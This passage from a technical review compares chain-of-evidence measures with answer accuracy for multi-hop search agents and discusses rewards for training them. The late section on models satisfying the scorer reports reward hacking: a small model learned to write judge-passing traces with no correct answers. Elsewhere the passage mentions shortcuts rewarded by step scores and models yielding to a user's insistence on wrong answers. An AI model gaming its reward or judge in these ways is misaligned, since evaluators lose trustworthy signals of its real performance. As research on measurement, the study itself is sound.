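A chain measure and answer accuracy disagree when a model gives the right answer after a faulty chain, as in run 1, or the wrong answer after a good chain, as in run 2. In Chu and colleagues' study, where models received all the passages, 28 of the 2,598 responses combined a correct answer with a globally insufficient trace, and 199 combined a wrong answer with a sufficient one. Disagreement can be much more common when models have to search, or when the measure also requires sound steps or an efficient route.

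Run 3 wouldn't show up in such a comparison, only in tests that change the evidence, such as the Behavioral Necessity Rate.

### Right answers after faulty searches

Besides testing GraphRail, Jeon and colleagues sorted the errors in their 1,500 Search-R1 traces by type. The agent had searched Wikipedia by matching words. People labelled the traces, using a language model's suggested labels as a guide. The table shows the labels for traces that ended in a correct answer.

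| Percentage of correct answers | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 80.4 | 44.9 | 56.3 |
| Claim made without evidence | 11.3 | 21.6 | 31.0 |
| Claim wrongly drawn from an irrelevant document | 4.3 | 29.9 | 9.1 |
| Poor reasoning from the gold document | 2.5 | 3.6 | 0.0 |
| Failed searches, wrong sub-questions or garbled output | 1.5 | 0.0 | 3.6 |

More than half of the correct answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA followed a faulty trace. The MuSiQue figures are much less certain, because Search-R1 answered only about 55 of those questions correctly.

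Comparing these figures with the labels for all 1,500 traces shows how often Search-R1 still reached the right answer after each kind of error. When it made a claim without evidence, it did so in about 49% of cases on HotpotQA, 57% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16% on MuSiQue. It did worse when it drew a claim from an irrelevant document, with figures of 16%, 30% and 3%. The most likely explanation is that many of the unsupported claims were correct facts from the model's training. The high figures on 2WikiMultiHopQA probably also include lucky guesses on its many yes-or-no questions.

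These rates come from one agent with a fairly basic search tool. A better tool would leave fewer gaps for the agent to fill from memory. The suggested labels may also have influenced the annotators who checked them, and Jeon and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed.

### Counting hops against the gold chain

Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, compared traces with the gold chain instead. They define a hop as a step that takes evidence from a new document, so going back to the same document doesn't add a hop. Annotators put each response into one of seven categories:

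| Hops compared with the gold chain | Category | Example from the Orla question |
|---|---|---|
| Same number | Fully correct hops | A, B, C |
| Same number | Partially correct hops | A, D, C |
| Fewer | Fully correct hops | A, C |
| Fewer | Partially correct hops | A, D |
| More | Trailing irrelevance: the extra hops follow the required ones | A, B, C, E |
| More | Early irrelevance: the extra hops come before or between the required ones | A, E, B, C |
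| Any number | Question misinterpretation | Looking for the country where the bicycle is sold |

Run 1 used A and D, so it has fewer hops than the gold chain, and only some of Run 1's hops are correct. An annotator might also say that it misinterpreted the question. Run 2 has trailing irrelevance if its search for E counts as a hop.

Annotators separately marked whether a response covered all the necessary documents and whether it showed "overthinking". A response counted as overthinking if it included unneeded details from the gold documents or checked the same entity or relation more than twice.

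An earlier version of the scheme had ten categories, some of which depended on the answer. One was for traces with every hop correct but a wrong answer, and another was for traces that skipped a hop and still reached the correct answer. The final categories don't depend on the answer, so chain quality can be compared with answer correctness.

Yadav and colleagues took 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Six models answered them from the supplied text: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, and four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. After discarding cases where the text did not contain the answer, the researchers had 1,080 annotated responses.

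On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models had fully correct hops in about 80% of responses, and accuracy was nearly perfect. On HotpotQA, accuracy was also high, but models often took more hops than necessary. The gap between chain quality and accuracy was widest for DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue, where its accuracy was very high but its share of fully correct chains was much lower.

Yet Yadav and colleagues also report that correct answers came "almost exclusively" from fully correct chains. This finding combines the correct answers of all six models, whereas the gap on MuSiQue concerns only DeepSeek-R1. If, for example, DeepSeek-R1 answered 80% of the MuSiQue questions correctly and had fully correct hops on 50%, at least 30 of every 80 correct answers would have come from imperfect chains. "Almost exclusively" would then be wrong for DeepSeek-R1, although most of the combined correct answers could still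 come from fully correct chains if the other five models had smaller gaps. "Mostly" is therefore a safer description of the overall result.

On questions that leave a relation implicit, such as who someone's grandchild is, 37% of DeepSeek-R1's responses had trailing irrelevance, meaning they completed every required hop before going on to something else. These traces are inefficient rather than wrong, so correct answers are unsurprising. Wrong answers were more common with early irrelevance than with trailing irrelevance.

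The order of annotation may have made chains and answers appear to agree more than they did. These annotators, unlike Chu and colleagues', checked the answer before they chose a category, so they may have judged a chain more leniently when they knew it led to the right answer.

Yadav and colleagues also write that overthinking on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA almost always led to a wrong answer, which is harder to accept. Depending on the model, 19% to 41% of 2WikiMultiHopQA responses involved overthinking, so the claim can't be true if accuracy was nearly perfect. They may have meant that most of the few wrong answers involved overthinking.

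They also tested whether GPT-4.1 mini could replace the annotators. The model listed the hops in a response and then chose a category. The table shows how often it agreed with the annotators.

| Model that wrote the response | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 91.1 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.0 | 91.1 | 62.6 |
| Llama 70B (distilled) | 72.0 | 92.6 | 75.0 |
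| Qwen 14B (distilled) | 65.3 | 88.2 | 78.3 |
| Llama 8B (distilled) | 65.3 | 73.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen 7B (distilled) | 66.6 | 75.0 | 46.6 |

The judge agreed with people most often on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but labelling every response there "fully correct" would have matched people's labels about 80% of the time for most models. On MuSiQue, the judge chose a different category from people for more than a third of DeepSeek-R1's responses. An automatic version of the study could therefore get the size of DeepSeek-R1's gap quite wrong.

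### Wrong answers after finding the evidence

Jeon and colleagues have no label for an error-free trace with a wrong answer. They put traces that were close to correct but failed when the agent extracted its answer into a category called "Others". These made up 9.2% of all traces on HotpotQA, 5.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 6.6% on MuSiQue. All of them had wrong answers, and they account for about a fifth of all wrong answers on HotpotQA.

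The gap is often much larger when the chain measure only checks whether the evidence appeared in the search results. *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026) reports, for 540 questions, how often an agent's searches listed the target paper. The table compares two search settings.

| Outcome (% of questions) | Raw search | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, target never listed | 61.7 | 11.9 |
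| Wrong, target listed but not inspected | 12.4 | 51.3 |
| Wrong, target inspected | 8.1 | 12.2 |
| Correct | 17.8 | 24.6 |

Keyword search almost eliminated failures in which the agent never came across the paper, but accuracy rose by only seven points. Most of those failures became cases in which the agent had the paper in its results but didn't look at it. In 143 of these 277 cases, the agent ran out of room for more text, in 24 it reached the turn limit, and in 110 it stopped normally.

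Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested where error correction fails. They had two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, answer multi-hop questions using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. In many of the tests, the conversation already contained a wrong answer, usually one the same model had given earlier without any documents.

Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised recall of the gold documents by 8.6 percentage points. Answer accuracy changed by 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0. The agents did not open a gold page more often, which probably explains why accuracy barely changed. Even when the researchers put a gold page at the top of the first results, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of their attempts.

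In another test, the researchers put the decisive passages directly into the agent's instructions. Qwen3.5 then answered correctly in 44 of 50 attempts, but Nemotron in only 21 of 52. In 19 of the 51 attempts that ran to completion, Nemotron kept searching until it reached the limit and then returned nothing. It could evidently use the passages, because it answered the same questions correctly 89% of the time when it had no search tool. A gold-evidence score would be high for these attempts, but accuracy would be low because the agent didn't stop searching.

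The researchers also kept the passages the same and changed only the conversation. Nemotron answered correctly 73.2% of the time when the passages contained the answer, but 40.3% of the time when a user also insisted on a wrong answer. No measure of the supplied evidence could detect this difference.

For another model, gpt-oss, insistence lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4%. Of the questions it had answered correctly without this pressure, it declined to answer 34 and accepted the user's wrong answer on 19. Both outcomes count equally as errors in answer accuracy, although a user would probably prefer no answer to a false confirmation.

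### Rankings of models and results on single questions

The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. *MC-Search* reports both answer F1 and Hit per Step, the share of gold hops whose evidence a model retrieved. The table shows both scores for two of the paper's five question shapes.

| Model | Text-only: Hit per Step | Text-only: answer F1 | Text-initiated: Hit per Step | Text-initiated: answer F1 |
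|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.6 | 27.4 | 25.1 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.9 | 31.0 | 27.2 | 30.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 21.8 | 34.8 | 19.1 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 34.5 | 19.5 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.6 | 34.0 | 25.2 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.4 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 31.5 |

On text-only chains, Claude had the best Hit per Step and the lowest F1 of the four proprietary models. On chains that begin with text and later need an image, GPT-4o mini came first on Hit per Step and last on F1. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1 on these chains, but retrieved less of the gold evidence than the other proprietary models.

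A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. Across the six models, the rank correlation between Hit per Step and F1 is 0.31 on image-initiated chains, 0.20 on parallel forks, 0.14 on multi-image forks, 0.09 on text-only chains and −0.14 on text-initiated chains. Six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results don't justify using either measure as a substitute for the other.

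Memory doesn't seem to be the main cause of the reversal between GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On text-initiated chains, their F1 scores differed by less than 4 points without retrieval and by 15 points with it. Word overlap doesn't fully explain Claude's low F1, because the benchmark's judge model also ranked Claude fifth out of six on text-only chains. Hit per Step's exact matching may account for some of the difference, and the ranking might change if near-identical evidence counted for every model.

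Even a complete reversal between models would not mean that finding the evidence is useless. Suppose that two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Complete chains | Correct with a complete chain | Correct without one | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 30 of 60 (50%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 34 |
| Model Y | 40 | 32 of 40 (80%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 44 |

Model X completes more chains but gives fewer correct answers. Within each model, though, a correct answer is at least four times as likely when the chain is complete, which comparing only the averages would not show.

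Averages can also hide disagreement. Of runs 1 and 2, one has a correct answer and the other has a good chain, so both rates are 50% even though the measures disagree on each run. Yadav and colleagues plot each model's accuracy against its share of fully correct chains and describe the line where the two are equal as perfect alignment. A model on that line may still have many correct answers with faulty chains if it has equally many wrong answers with good ones. To detect these mismatches, an evaluator has to compare the chain and the answer for each question.

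### Predicting correctness from a search graph

*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for 1,350 traces from five search agents, which each attempted 270 difficult web research questions. Many of the traces were far longer than those in the usual multi-hop datasets. For example, the agent MiroThinker made around 100 searches for a typical question from the benchmark BrowseComp.

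SearchAtlas turns each trace into a graph whose nodes are the question, each search, the final answer and the model's prior knowledge. An arrow from one search to another means the later search used something the earlier one found. Other arrows show which searches used a requirement from the question, responded to a failed search or supported the answer. If nothing in the retrieved text supports part of the answer, an arrow runs from prior knowledge to the answer.

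A program extracts the searches and their results, then GPT-5.2 works out the connections one search at a time. These connections had an average F1 of 86.0% when compared with 100 graphs drawn by people. When Sang and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to produce whole graphs in one go, F1 was only 7.2% on the 50 graphs tested.

They then calculate three diagnostics. The formulas depend on whether the question is sequential, like the Orla question, or parallel, with requirements that can be checked in any order.

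| Diagnostic | Sequential questions | Parallel questions |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the path to the answer | Share of the evidence arrows leading to the answer that lie on the longest path | Share of those arrows that go directly to the answer |
| Use of the question's requirements | Share of requirements addressed on the longest path | Share addressed by searches that directly support the answer |
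| Reliance on prior knowledge | Whether prior knowledge directly supplies part of the answer | Unsupported information used in the searches that directly support the answer, divided by the number of those searches |

After putting the diagnostics on a common scale, Sang and colleagues add the first two and subtract the third.

In run 1, the search for A provides the name Velden Works, the search for D uses it, and D appears to support "Norway". Both arrows lie on one path, so the shape is perfect. But nothing on the path covers the founder or the birthplace, which lowers the second diagnostic.

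Run 2's answer, "Sweden", is wrong, and no retrieved passage supports it, so it has to come from prior knowledge. SearchAtlas would therefore score the run poorly, in line with answer accuracy. The run's gold-evidence F1, however, was 0.86, which indicates a good chain despite the wrong answer.

Sang and colleagues measure how well the score predicts correctness with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. They calculate the AUC separately for each agent and average the results.

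| Questions | AUC, shape only | AUC, shape and requirements | AUC, full score | Accuracy, lowest-scoring third | Accuracy, highest-scoring third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (150, sequential) | 0.714 | 0.816 | 0.855 | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| WebWalker-Hard (70, parallel) | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.840 | 47.0% | 94.8% |
| DeepSearchQA (25, sequential) | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 16.7% | 73.2% |
| DeepSearchQA (25, parallel) | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 4.8% | 63.4% |

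A search's position in the graph matters a lot. On BrowseComp, counting the requirements that an agent addressed anywhere in its trace had an AUC of 0.459, slightly worse than chance. Counting only those on the longest path to the answer raised the AUC to 0.764.

Chain scores and answer accuracy can still disagree often with an AUC of about 0.85. On BrowseComp, 44% of the traces in the top-scoring third had wrong answers, and on WebWalker-Hard, 47% of the traces in the bottom third had correct ones.

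The meaning of a high score also depends on the agent. The weakest agent, which used Qwen3-32B, had an AUC of 0.880 on BrowseComp, but only 20% of the highest-scoring fifth of its sequential traces had correct answers. It answered only 14 of the 175 sequential questions correctly, so even a perfect ranking would have left most of that fifth wrong. A score can therefore have a high AUC for an agent even when a high-scoring trace from that agent is unlikely to be right.

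Sang and colleagues also used the score to predict whether each answer was correct. The prediction was right for 77.6% of traces, compared with 73.8% for a GPT-5.2 judge that read the complete trace without the correct answer. This comparison favors the graph score because its cutoffs came from each agent's results on other questions, while the judge had no such information and accepted fewer than half of the correct answers.

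Question difficulty could explain part of the relationship between the score and accuracy. A hard question tends to produce both a scattered search and a wrong answer, even if the scattered search didn't cause the error. Four simple measures of effort, including the number of searches and trace length, had a combined AUC of 0.775 on BrowseComp. They did little better than chance on DeepSearchQA, where the graph score still did well, so effort isn't the whole explanation. Researchers would need several attempts by the same agent at the same question to separate out the effect of difficulty.

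### An audit of 100 disagreements

Sang and colleagues then examined 100 traces for which the score and the answer clearly disagreed. In 68, the score was high but the answer was wrong, and in the other 32, the score was low but the answer was correct.

| Agent | Overall accuracy | High score, wrong answer | Low score, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch with GPT-5 | 58.1% | 11 | 9 |
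| Tongyi DeepResearch | 57.4% | 4 | 9 |
| MiroThinker | 50.0% | 3 | 10 |
| WebSailor | 28.9% | 18 | 3 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch with Qwen3 | 17.8% | 32 | 1 |

Weak agents produced most of the 68 high-scoring wrong answers, partly because they gave more wrong answers overall. The agent with Qwen3 produced nearly half of the 68.

In one of these traces, the agent decided without evidence that the clues in a question pointed to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic. It kept collecting information about them, even after finding facts that contradicted the question. The score was still high because the searches used the question's requirements and formed a coherent path to the answer, and the diagnostics don't check whether the answer satisfies those requirements. The path in Run 1 is also coherent but leads to the wrong thing.

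Some low-scoring correct answers came from agents that relied on unverified prior knowledge that happened to be right. Others came from agents that searched too much. In one case, Tongyi DeepResearch reached the right answer through a series of nearly identical queries, which spread the support for its answer over many searches. The low score reflects the inefficient search, but the trace would be acceptable to an evaluator who only wants to know whether the evidence supports the answer.

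A language model helped assign causes to the 100 cases from a limited set of options. For a high-scoring wrong answer, the options were a wrong target, an answer at the wrong level of detail, and "uncertain". For a low-scoring correct answer, they were a shortcut, too much searching, and "uncertain". Neither list included an error in the graph or in the grading of the answer. Arrows from prior knowledge, which directly affect the score, had an F1 of only 75.8% against graphs made by people, so some of the 100 disagreements may be measurement errors that the audit attributed to the agents.

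### Disagreements that the measures create

Errors in scoring the answer can make a sound chain look as if it failed. In Pagadala and colleagues' main search experiments, a strict scorer rejected 23 of Nemotron's answers because the answer line was in bold. Ignoring the bold type raised Nemotron's number of correct answers with the decisive passages from 21 to 25, but did not change the overall conclusions.

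*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), a study of the faithfulness and efficiency of written reasoning, has people review every response that the automatic checker marked as incorrect. This recovers correct answers that the checker rejected, so good chains with those answers are no longer counted as disagreements. The review doesn't cover wrong answers that the checker accepted, so a bad chain that led to one is still counted as a disagreement.

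The question or the reference answer can also be at fault, as Chu and colleagues found when they screened MuSiQue.

The number of reasoning traces counted as flawed can depend on an arbitrary cutoff. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three judge models score each step 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if it is partly flawed and 0 if it is wrong, and a trace counts as flawed if its average is below 0.8. The researchers tested cutoffs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms, but another reasonable choice would give a different number of answers that are "right for the wrong reasons". At 0.8, a four-step trace with one wrong step is flawed because it averages 0.75, but a five-step trace with one wrong step passes because it averages exactly 0.8. Both would pass with a cutoff of 0.7, and both would fail under Chu and colleagues' rule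 that every step must be sound.

The judges add further uncertainty. On a sample of 500 steps, their agreement was substantial but far from complete (Fleiss' kappa of 0.657).

An evaluator can often find the source of a disagreement by checking the individual trace:

| Disagreement | Possible fault in the model | Possible fault in the measure | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, low chain score | It remembered or guessed the answer, or its errors cancelled out | The trace used valid evidence or a valid route that the annotators did not mark | Read the unmatched steps against the retrieved text, then remove or change that text and ask again |
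| Right answer, low chain score | It searched far more than necessary | The score treats inefficiency as a reasoning error | Check whether the answer still follows once the surplus steps are gone |
| Wrong answer, high chain score | It never opened the evidence, contradicted it or failed to answer | The score gives credit for retrieving a passage, not for using it | Check whether the passage reached the model and whether the written steps use it |
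| Wrong answer, high chain score | It followed a coherent path to the wrong target | The answer scorer or the reference answer is wrong | Grade the answer by hand against the question and the gold evidence |

An evaluator who checks only the disagreements will miss errors that affect both measures. If an answer scorer wrongly accepts "Sweden" and a chain scorer ignores the submitted answer, run 2 will appear to be a complete success. The evaluator also needs to check a random sample of the traces on which the two measures agree.

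## Training models on chain measures

Developers also use chain measures as training targets, hoping that better chains will produce more correct answers, or at least answers that people can check. But a measure can become less informative once developers train a model on it, because the model may learn to raise its score without reasoning better.

### What a reward for the answer alone teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and training makes the attempts with higher rewards more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others:

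Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose the three Orla runs were attempts by one model, and only a correct answer earned a reward. Runs 1 and 3 would each get a reward of 1 and an advantage of 0.71, while run 2 would get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −1.41. In the simplest version, every step of a run receives the same advantage. Training would therefore encourage run 1's search for the factory and discourage run 2's search for the founder.

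Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens to attempts like run 2: with only a final reward, useful steps in a failed attempt earn nothing. The usual remedy is to add a reward for the steps:

Total reward = answer reward + format reward + weight × step reward

This doesn't always stop the model from learning shortcuts like the one in run 1. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) points out that many methods score a step by whether it leads to a correct answer, so a shortcut that usually gets the right answer still scores well.

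### CRAFT

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained models to write traces that a judge model can check. Their method, CRAFT, supplies the passages, so it trains reasoning but not searching. The model must write a plan that divides up the question, a list of the passages it will use, reasoning that cites only those passages, and an answer. It can earn up to one point from each of four rewards:

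- **Format:** 1 if every part is present and in order.
- **Citations:** 1 if the listed passages are exactly the gold evidence, 0.5 if they overlap with it, and 0 otherwise.
- **Answer:** 1 for an exact match.
- **Judge:** the share of four checks that the trace passes. The judge checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the listed passages, whether the answer follows from it, and whether the cited passages support its claims.

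The table shows how the Orla runs would score under these rewards, assuming that each run listed the passages it retrieved or received and that the judge followed its checks literally.

| Run | Format | Citations | Answer | Judge | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 2.25 | −1.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1.02 |

None of the checks compares the plan with the question, so run 1 passes all four if its plan was to find the firm and then the firm's location. CRAFT would still encourage run 1, though less than an answer-only reward would. Run 3 gets full marks, although its answer doesn't depend on A or B.

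Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on 20,000 questions from MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The table shows exact match and then faithfulness for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters. Faithfulness here is the share of traces that the judge accepts as consistent overall.

| Version | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
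| Fine-tuned on example responses | 31.0 / 51.2 | 57.8 / 83.4 | 62.7 / 79.0 |
| CRAFT without the judge reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| Full CRAFT | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

Adding a judge reward for faithfulness raised both exact match and faithfulness in all 12 comparisons, which covered four versions of the trace format and three datasets. The average gains were 1.75 points in exact match and 1.89 in faithfulness. But most of the overall improvement in both scores came without the judge reward. The averages come from repeated evaluations, not repeated training, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

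One version of CRAFT wrote only reasoning and an answer. It was trained without the judge reward and earned points only for format and a correct answer, so it is a fairly direct test of answer-only training. Its faithfulness rose from 76.5% to 81.7% on MuSiQue and from 86.7% to 91.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and fell from 93.7% to 93.0% on HotpotQA. An answer-only reward doesn't necessarily make traces less faithful, at least when the model already has the passages. Writing the steps helped accuracy. A model trained to answer without reasoning reached only 60.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 78.2% for full CRAFT.

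In one MuSiQue example, the model had to identify the creator of *MacGruder and Loud*, the creator's nationality, and the average income for that nationality. The untrained model found the creator, Aaron Spelling, but confused him with someone else and concluded that he was English. It still gave the average income in the United States, which was the correct answer. After training, the model correctly identified Spelling as American and gave the same figure.

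The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. On MultiHop-RAG's news questions, exact match rose from 56.6% to 63.5% and faithfulness from 19.0% to 48.7%. At least 14.7% of the trained model's responses must therefore have had a correct answer but a trace that the judge rejected.

### Search-Align

Search-Align, the training method in *MC-Search*, teaches models to search by having them imitate the benchmark's gold chains. It turns the chains into conversations in which the model writes a sub-question, receives the evidence and explains what to do next. The table shows the average changes for two open models over the five question shapes.

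| Model | Answer F1 | Hit per Step | Rollout Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | +2.8 | +12.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +13.7 | +16.0 | −3.1 |

Better chains came with better answers on average, but not for every type of question. On text-only chains, InternVL's answer F1 rose from 34.8 to 38.5, its largest gain on any chain shape, while its Hit per Step fell from 21.8% to 20.5%. On questions that compare several images, its Hit per Step rose by 23.3 points but its F1 rose by only 3.5.

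Learning when to stop may explain part of the improvement. On text-only chains, InternVL's Rollout Deviation fell from 2.2 steps to 1.3. On questions whose chain starts from an image, Qwen2.5-VL's F1 rose from 26.3 to 45.7 after training, but the untrained model reached 40.3 when limited to one search.

After training, Qwen2.5-VL also had a higher Hit per Step on these questions than any of the four proprietary models. But its chains averaged only 2.23 out of 5 from the benchmark's judge, compared with 2.60 to 3.18 for the proprietary models. Because Search-Align trains directly on gold chains, a high Hit per Step may be a weaker sign of overall reasoning quality in a trained model than in an untrained one.

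### E-Closure

Chu and colleagues designed E-Closure to train the links between the evidence, the question, the trace and the answer. For each link, they change one side and train the model to change the other side with it. In the Orla example, the changes might be:

| Link | Change | What should change with it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence to step | Passage C says that Marsh was born in Denmark | The step about her birthplace |
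| Question to trace | The question asks where the firm has its factory | The whole trace |
| Trace to answer | The steps say Denmark, but the passages still say Norway | The answer |

The model also learns to write correct responses to the original and edited inputs. For each link, E-Closure then calculates:

Margin = average log-probability per token of the matching output − the same average for the other output

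Training pushes this margin towards at least 0.5 for both the original and the edited input. The answer gets its own margin because it is much shorter than the trace, which could outweigh it in a single score for the whole response.

Chu and colleagues compared E-Closure with three other kinds of fine-tuning, using three models and the 866 questions from their earlier study. Ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning with edited examples both raised average accuracy and local soundness but lowered global sufficiency, by about one point on average and by much more on MuSiQue. The table shows the MuSiQue results, averaged over the three models. "Response margins" applies the margins to whole responses instead of individual links.

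| Method | Answer accuracy | Local soundness | Global sufficiency | Both sound and sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.9 | 43.9 | 72.3 | 36.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.5 | 83.2 | 64.0 | 57.4 |
| Fine-tuning with edited examples | 74.7 | 85.5 | 65.5 | 60.3 |
| Response margins | 76.8 | 83.6 | 60.1 | 52.8 |
| E-Closure | 82.5 | 88.6 | 77.2 | 72.2 |

With response margins, accuracy rose by 20 points while global sufficiency fell by 12. So at least a sixth of the responses must have had a correct answer but a trace that led toward the wrong target or didn't establish the answer. A developer who tracked only accuracy and evidence support would have missed the decline in sufficiency. Still, every method increased the share of traces that were both sound and sufficient.

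E-Closure had the best averages over all three datasets: its accuracy was 92.8%, and 89.0% of its traces were both sound and sufficient. However, sound traces that miss the answer rose from 5.4% of responses before training to 6.2% after.

Removing the margins for one link at a time gives the best evidence here that improving a chain can improve the answer, because the training examples stayed the same. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 86.6% without the margins for the link from question to trace, and to 88.7% or 90.0% without those for either of the other links. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped build the training data and graded the results, which is a weakness, though Chu and colleagues also had people audit a sample of the trained models' responses.

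### Whether a step reward requires a correct answer

Reinforcement learning methods also differ in whether a run with a wrong answer can earn step rewards.

| Method | Basis of the step reward | Available when the answer is wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| HiPRAG | Avoiding needless searches and errors in steps without a search | No |
| PiCA | Increase in the estimated chance of a correct answer | Yes |
| PRO-Step | A judge's assessment of logic and evidence, combined with answer scores | Yes |

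Sun and colleagues explain that HiPRAG, Wu and colleagues' method, gives step rewards only if the answer and format are both correct. A model therefore can't earn them with a well-formed trace that ends in a wrong answer. But run 2 gets no reward for its correct hops, while run 1 qualifies for step rewards, and HiPRAG's test doesn't flag any of its searches as unnecessary. Sun and colleagues' method adds its step reward whether or not the answer is correct.

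*PiCA* trains a separate model to estimate the probability that a run will end in a correct answer. Each search then earns:

Step reward = log(estimated probability after the search) − log(estimated probability before it)

If finding the founder raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, the search earns a reward of 0.69. A repeated search that leaves the probability unchanged earns nothing. Run 2 could therefore earn rewards for all three gold hops. The model that estimates these probabilities was trained on about 60,000 MuSiQue traces, with labels for the searches that answered gold sub-questions. For other steps, it learns only from whether the run succeeded, so it may learn to give high estimates to shortcuts that often work.

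PRO-Step trains a judge to decide whether each step is logically valid and whether the retrieved text supports it. It then explores several next steps and ranks them using both the judge's verdicts and the final answers those steps lead to. Training makes the higher-ranked steps more likely. This could discourage run 1's search for the factory, even though the run ended in a correct answer.

Both methods improved answer accuracy. PiCA raised Qwen2.5-7B's average exact match over seven benchmarks to 42.6, which was 12.1% higher than with answer-only training. It beat the strongest competing method by only about 2%. Kim and colleagues found that removing the judge from PRO-Step lowered average exact match from 34.5 to 32.7.

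They suggest that the judge is particularly helpful for multi-hop questions, but the results are mixed. It added 2.7 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.9 on HotpotQA but only 0.2 on MuSiQue, and it added 2.0 on the single-hop questions of PopQA. The main results for both methods are answer scores, so they don't show how much the chains themselves improved.

### Models that learn to satisfy the scorer

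CRAFT's smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, is the clearest example of a chain score becoming uninformative about answer accuracy. In the version without a plan, training raised faithfulness from 1.5–4.3% to 83.8–90.8% across three datasets, but exact match was 0 on all of them. The model could have done better, since it scored 23.9–36.7% when trained to give only an answer. It had evidently learned to write traces that passed the judge without answering the question. HiPRAG's rule would have withheld the step rewards from these traces.

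The 7B model did not have this problem. Two annotators checked 500 of its MuSiQue traces for evidence support and passed 78.4%, compared with 80.0% for the judge. The judge still accepted 25 of the 108 traces the annotators rejected. Liu and colleagues used the same judge for training and evaluation and had no one check the untrained model's traces, so it isn't clear whether training made the judge more likely to accept unsupported traces.

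A chain score can also fall for reasons unrelated to reasoning. In a version with a plan but no list of passages, the 3B model's exact match on HotpotQA rose from 38.5% to 53.1% during training, while its faithfulness fell from 70.0% to 7.3%. Only 9.6% of its traces followed the required format, which probably explains most of the fall.

Rewards for efficiency can backfire too. PiCA penalizes each search from the third onwards, so it would penalize the search for passage C in the Orla question. When a model was trained with this penalty and an answer reward but no step reward, its responses became shorter and its answer scores collapsed after about 100 training steps. Adding the step reward prevented this, but the experiment doesn't show whether the model still made useful checks, such as looking for a second source for the founder's name.

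Kim and colleagues tested how well scorers select traces as the number of candidates grows. They generated 128 traces per question and selected the one with the highest score. With two scorers that check logic but not evidence, answers often got worse as candidates were added, because larger pools contained more convincing but unsupported traces. With PRO-Step's judge, answer quality remained stable, but selecting the top trace was clearly better than a majority vote only on HotpotQA, where F1 was 4.9 points higher. They didn't train a model against the scorers, and doing so could expose further weaknesses.

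None of these experiments directly tests whether models learn to cite gold passages without using them. A CRAFT model, for example, could recognize and list the gold passages but answer from memory. If the passages supported its written claims, it would receive the full citation and judge rewards.

### Dependence on the evidence after training

*MC-Search* reports that retrieval contributed more to answers after Search-Align training. For Qwen2.5-VL on questions whose chain starts from an image, the F1 gain from retrieval rose from 8.7 to 28.1 points. Subtracting the gain from the total F1 gives a score without retrieval of 17.65 both before and after training. The scores without retrieval also stay the same after training for both models on every question shape, so the developers apparently reused the untrained models' scores. Training may have taught the models some of the facts in the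 collection, which only a new closed-book test of the trained models could measure.

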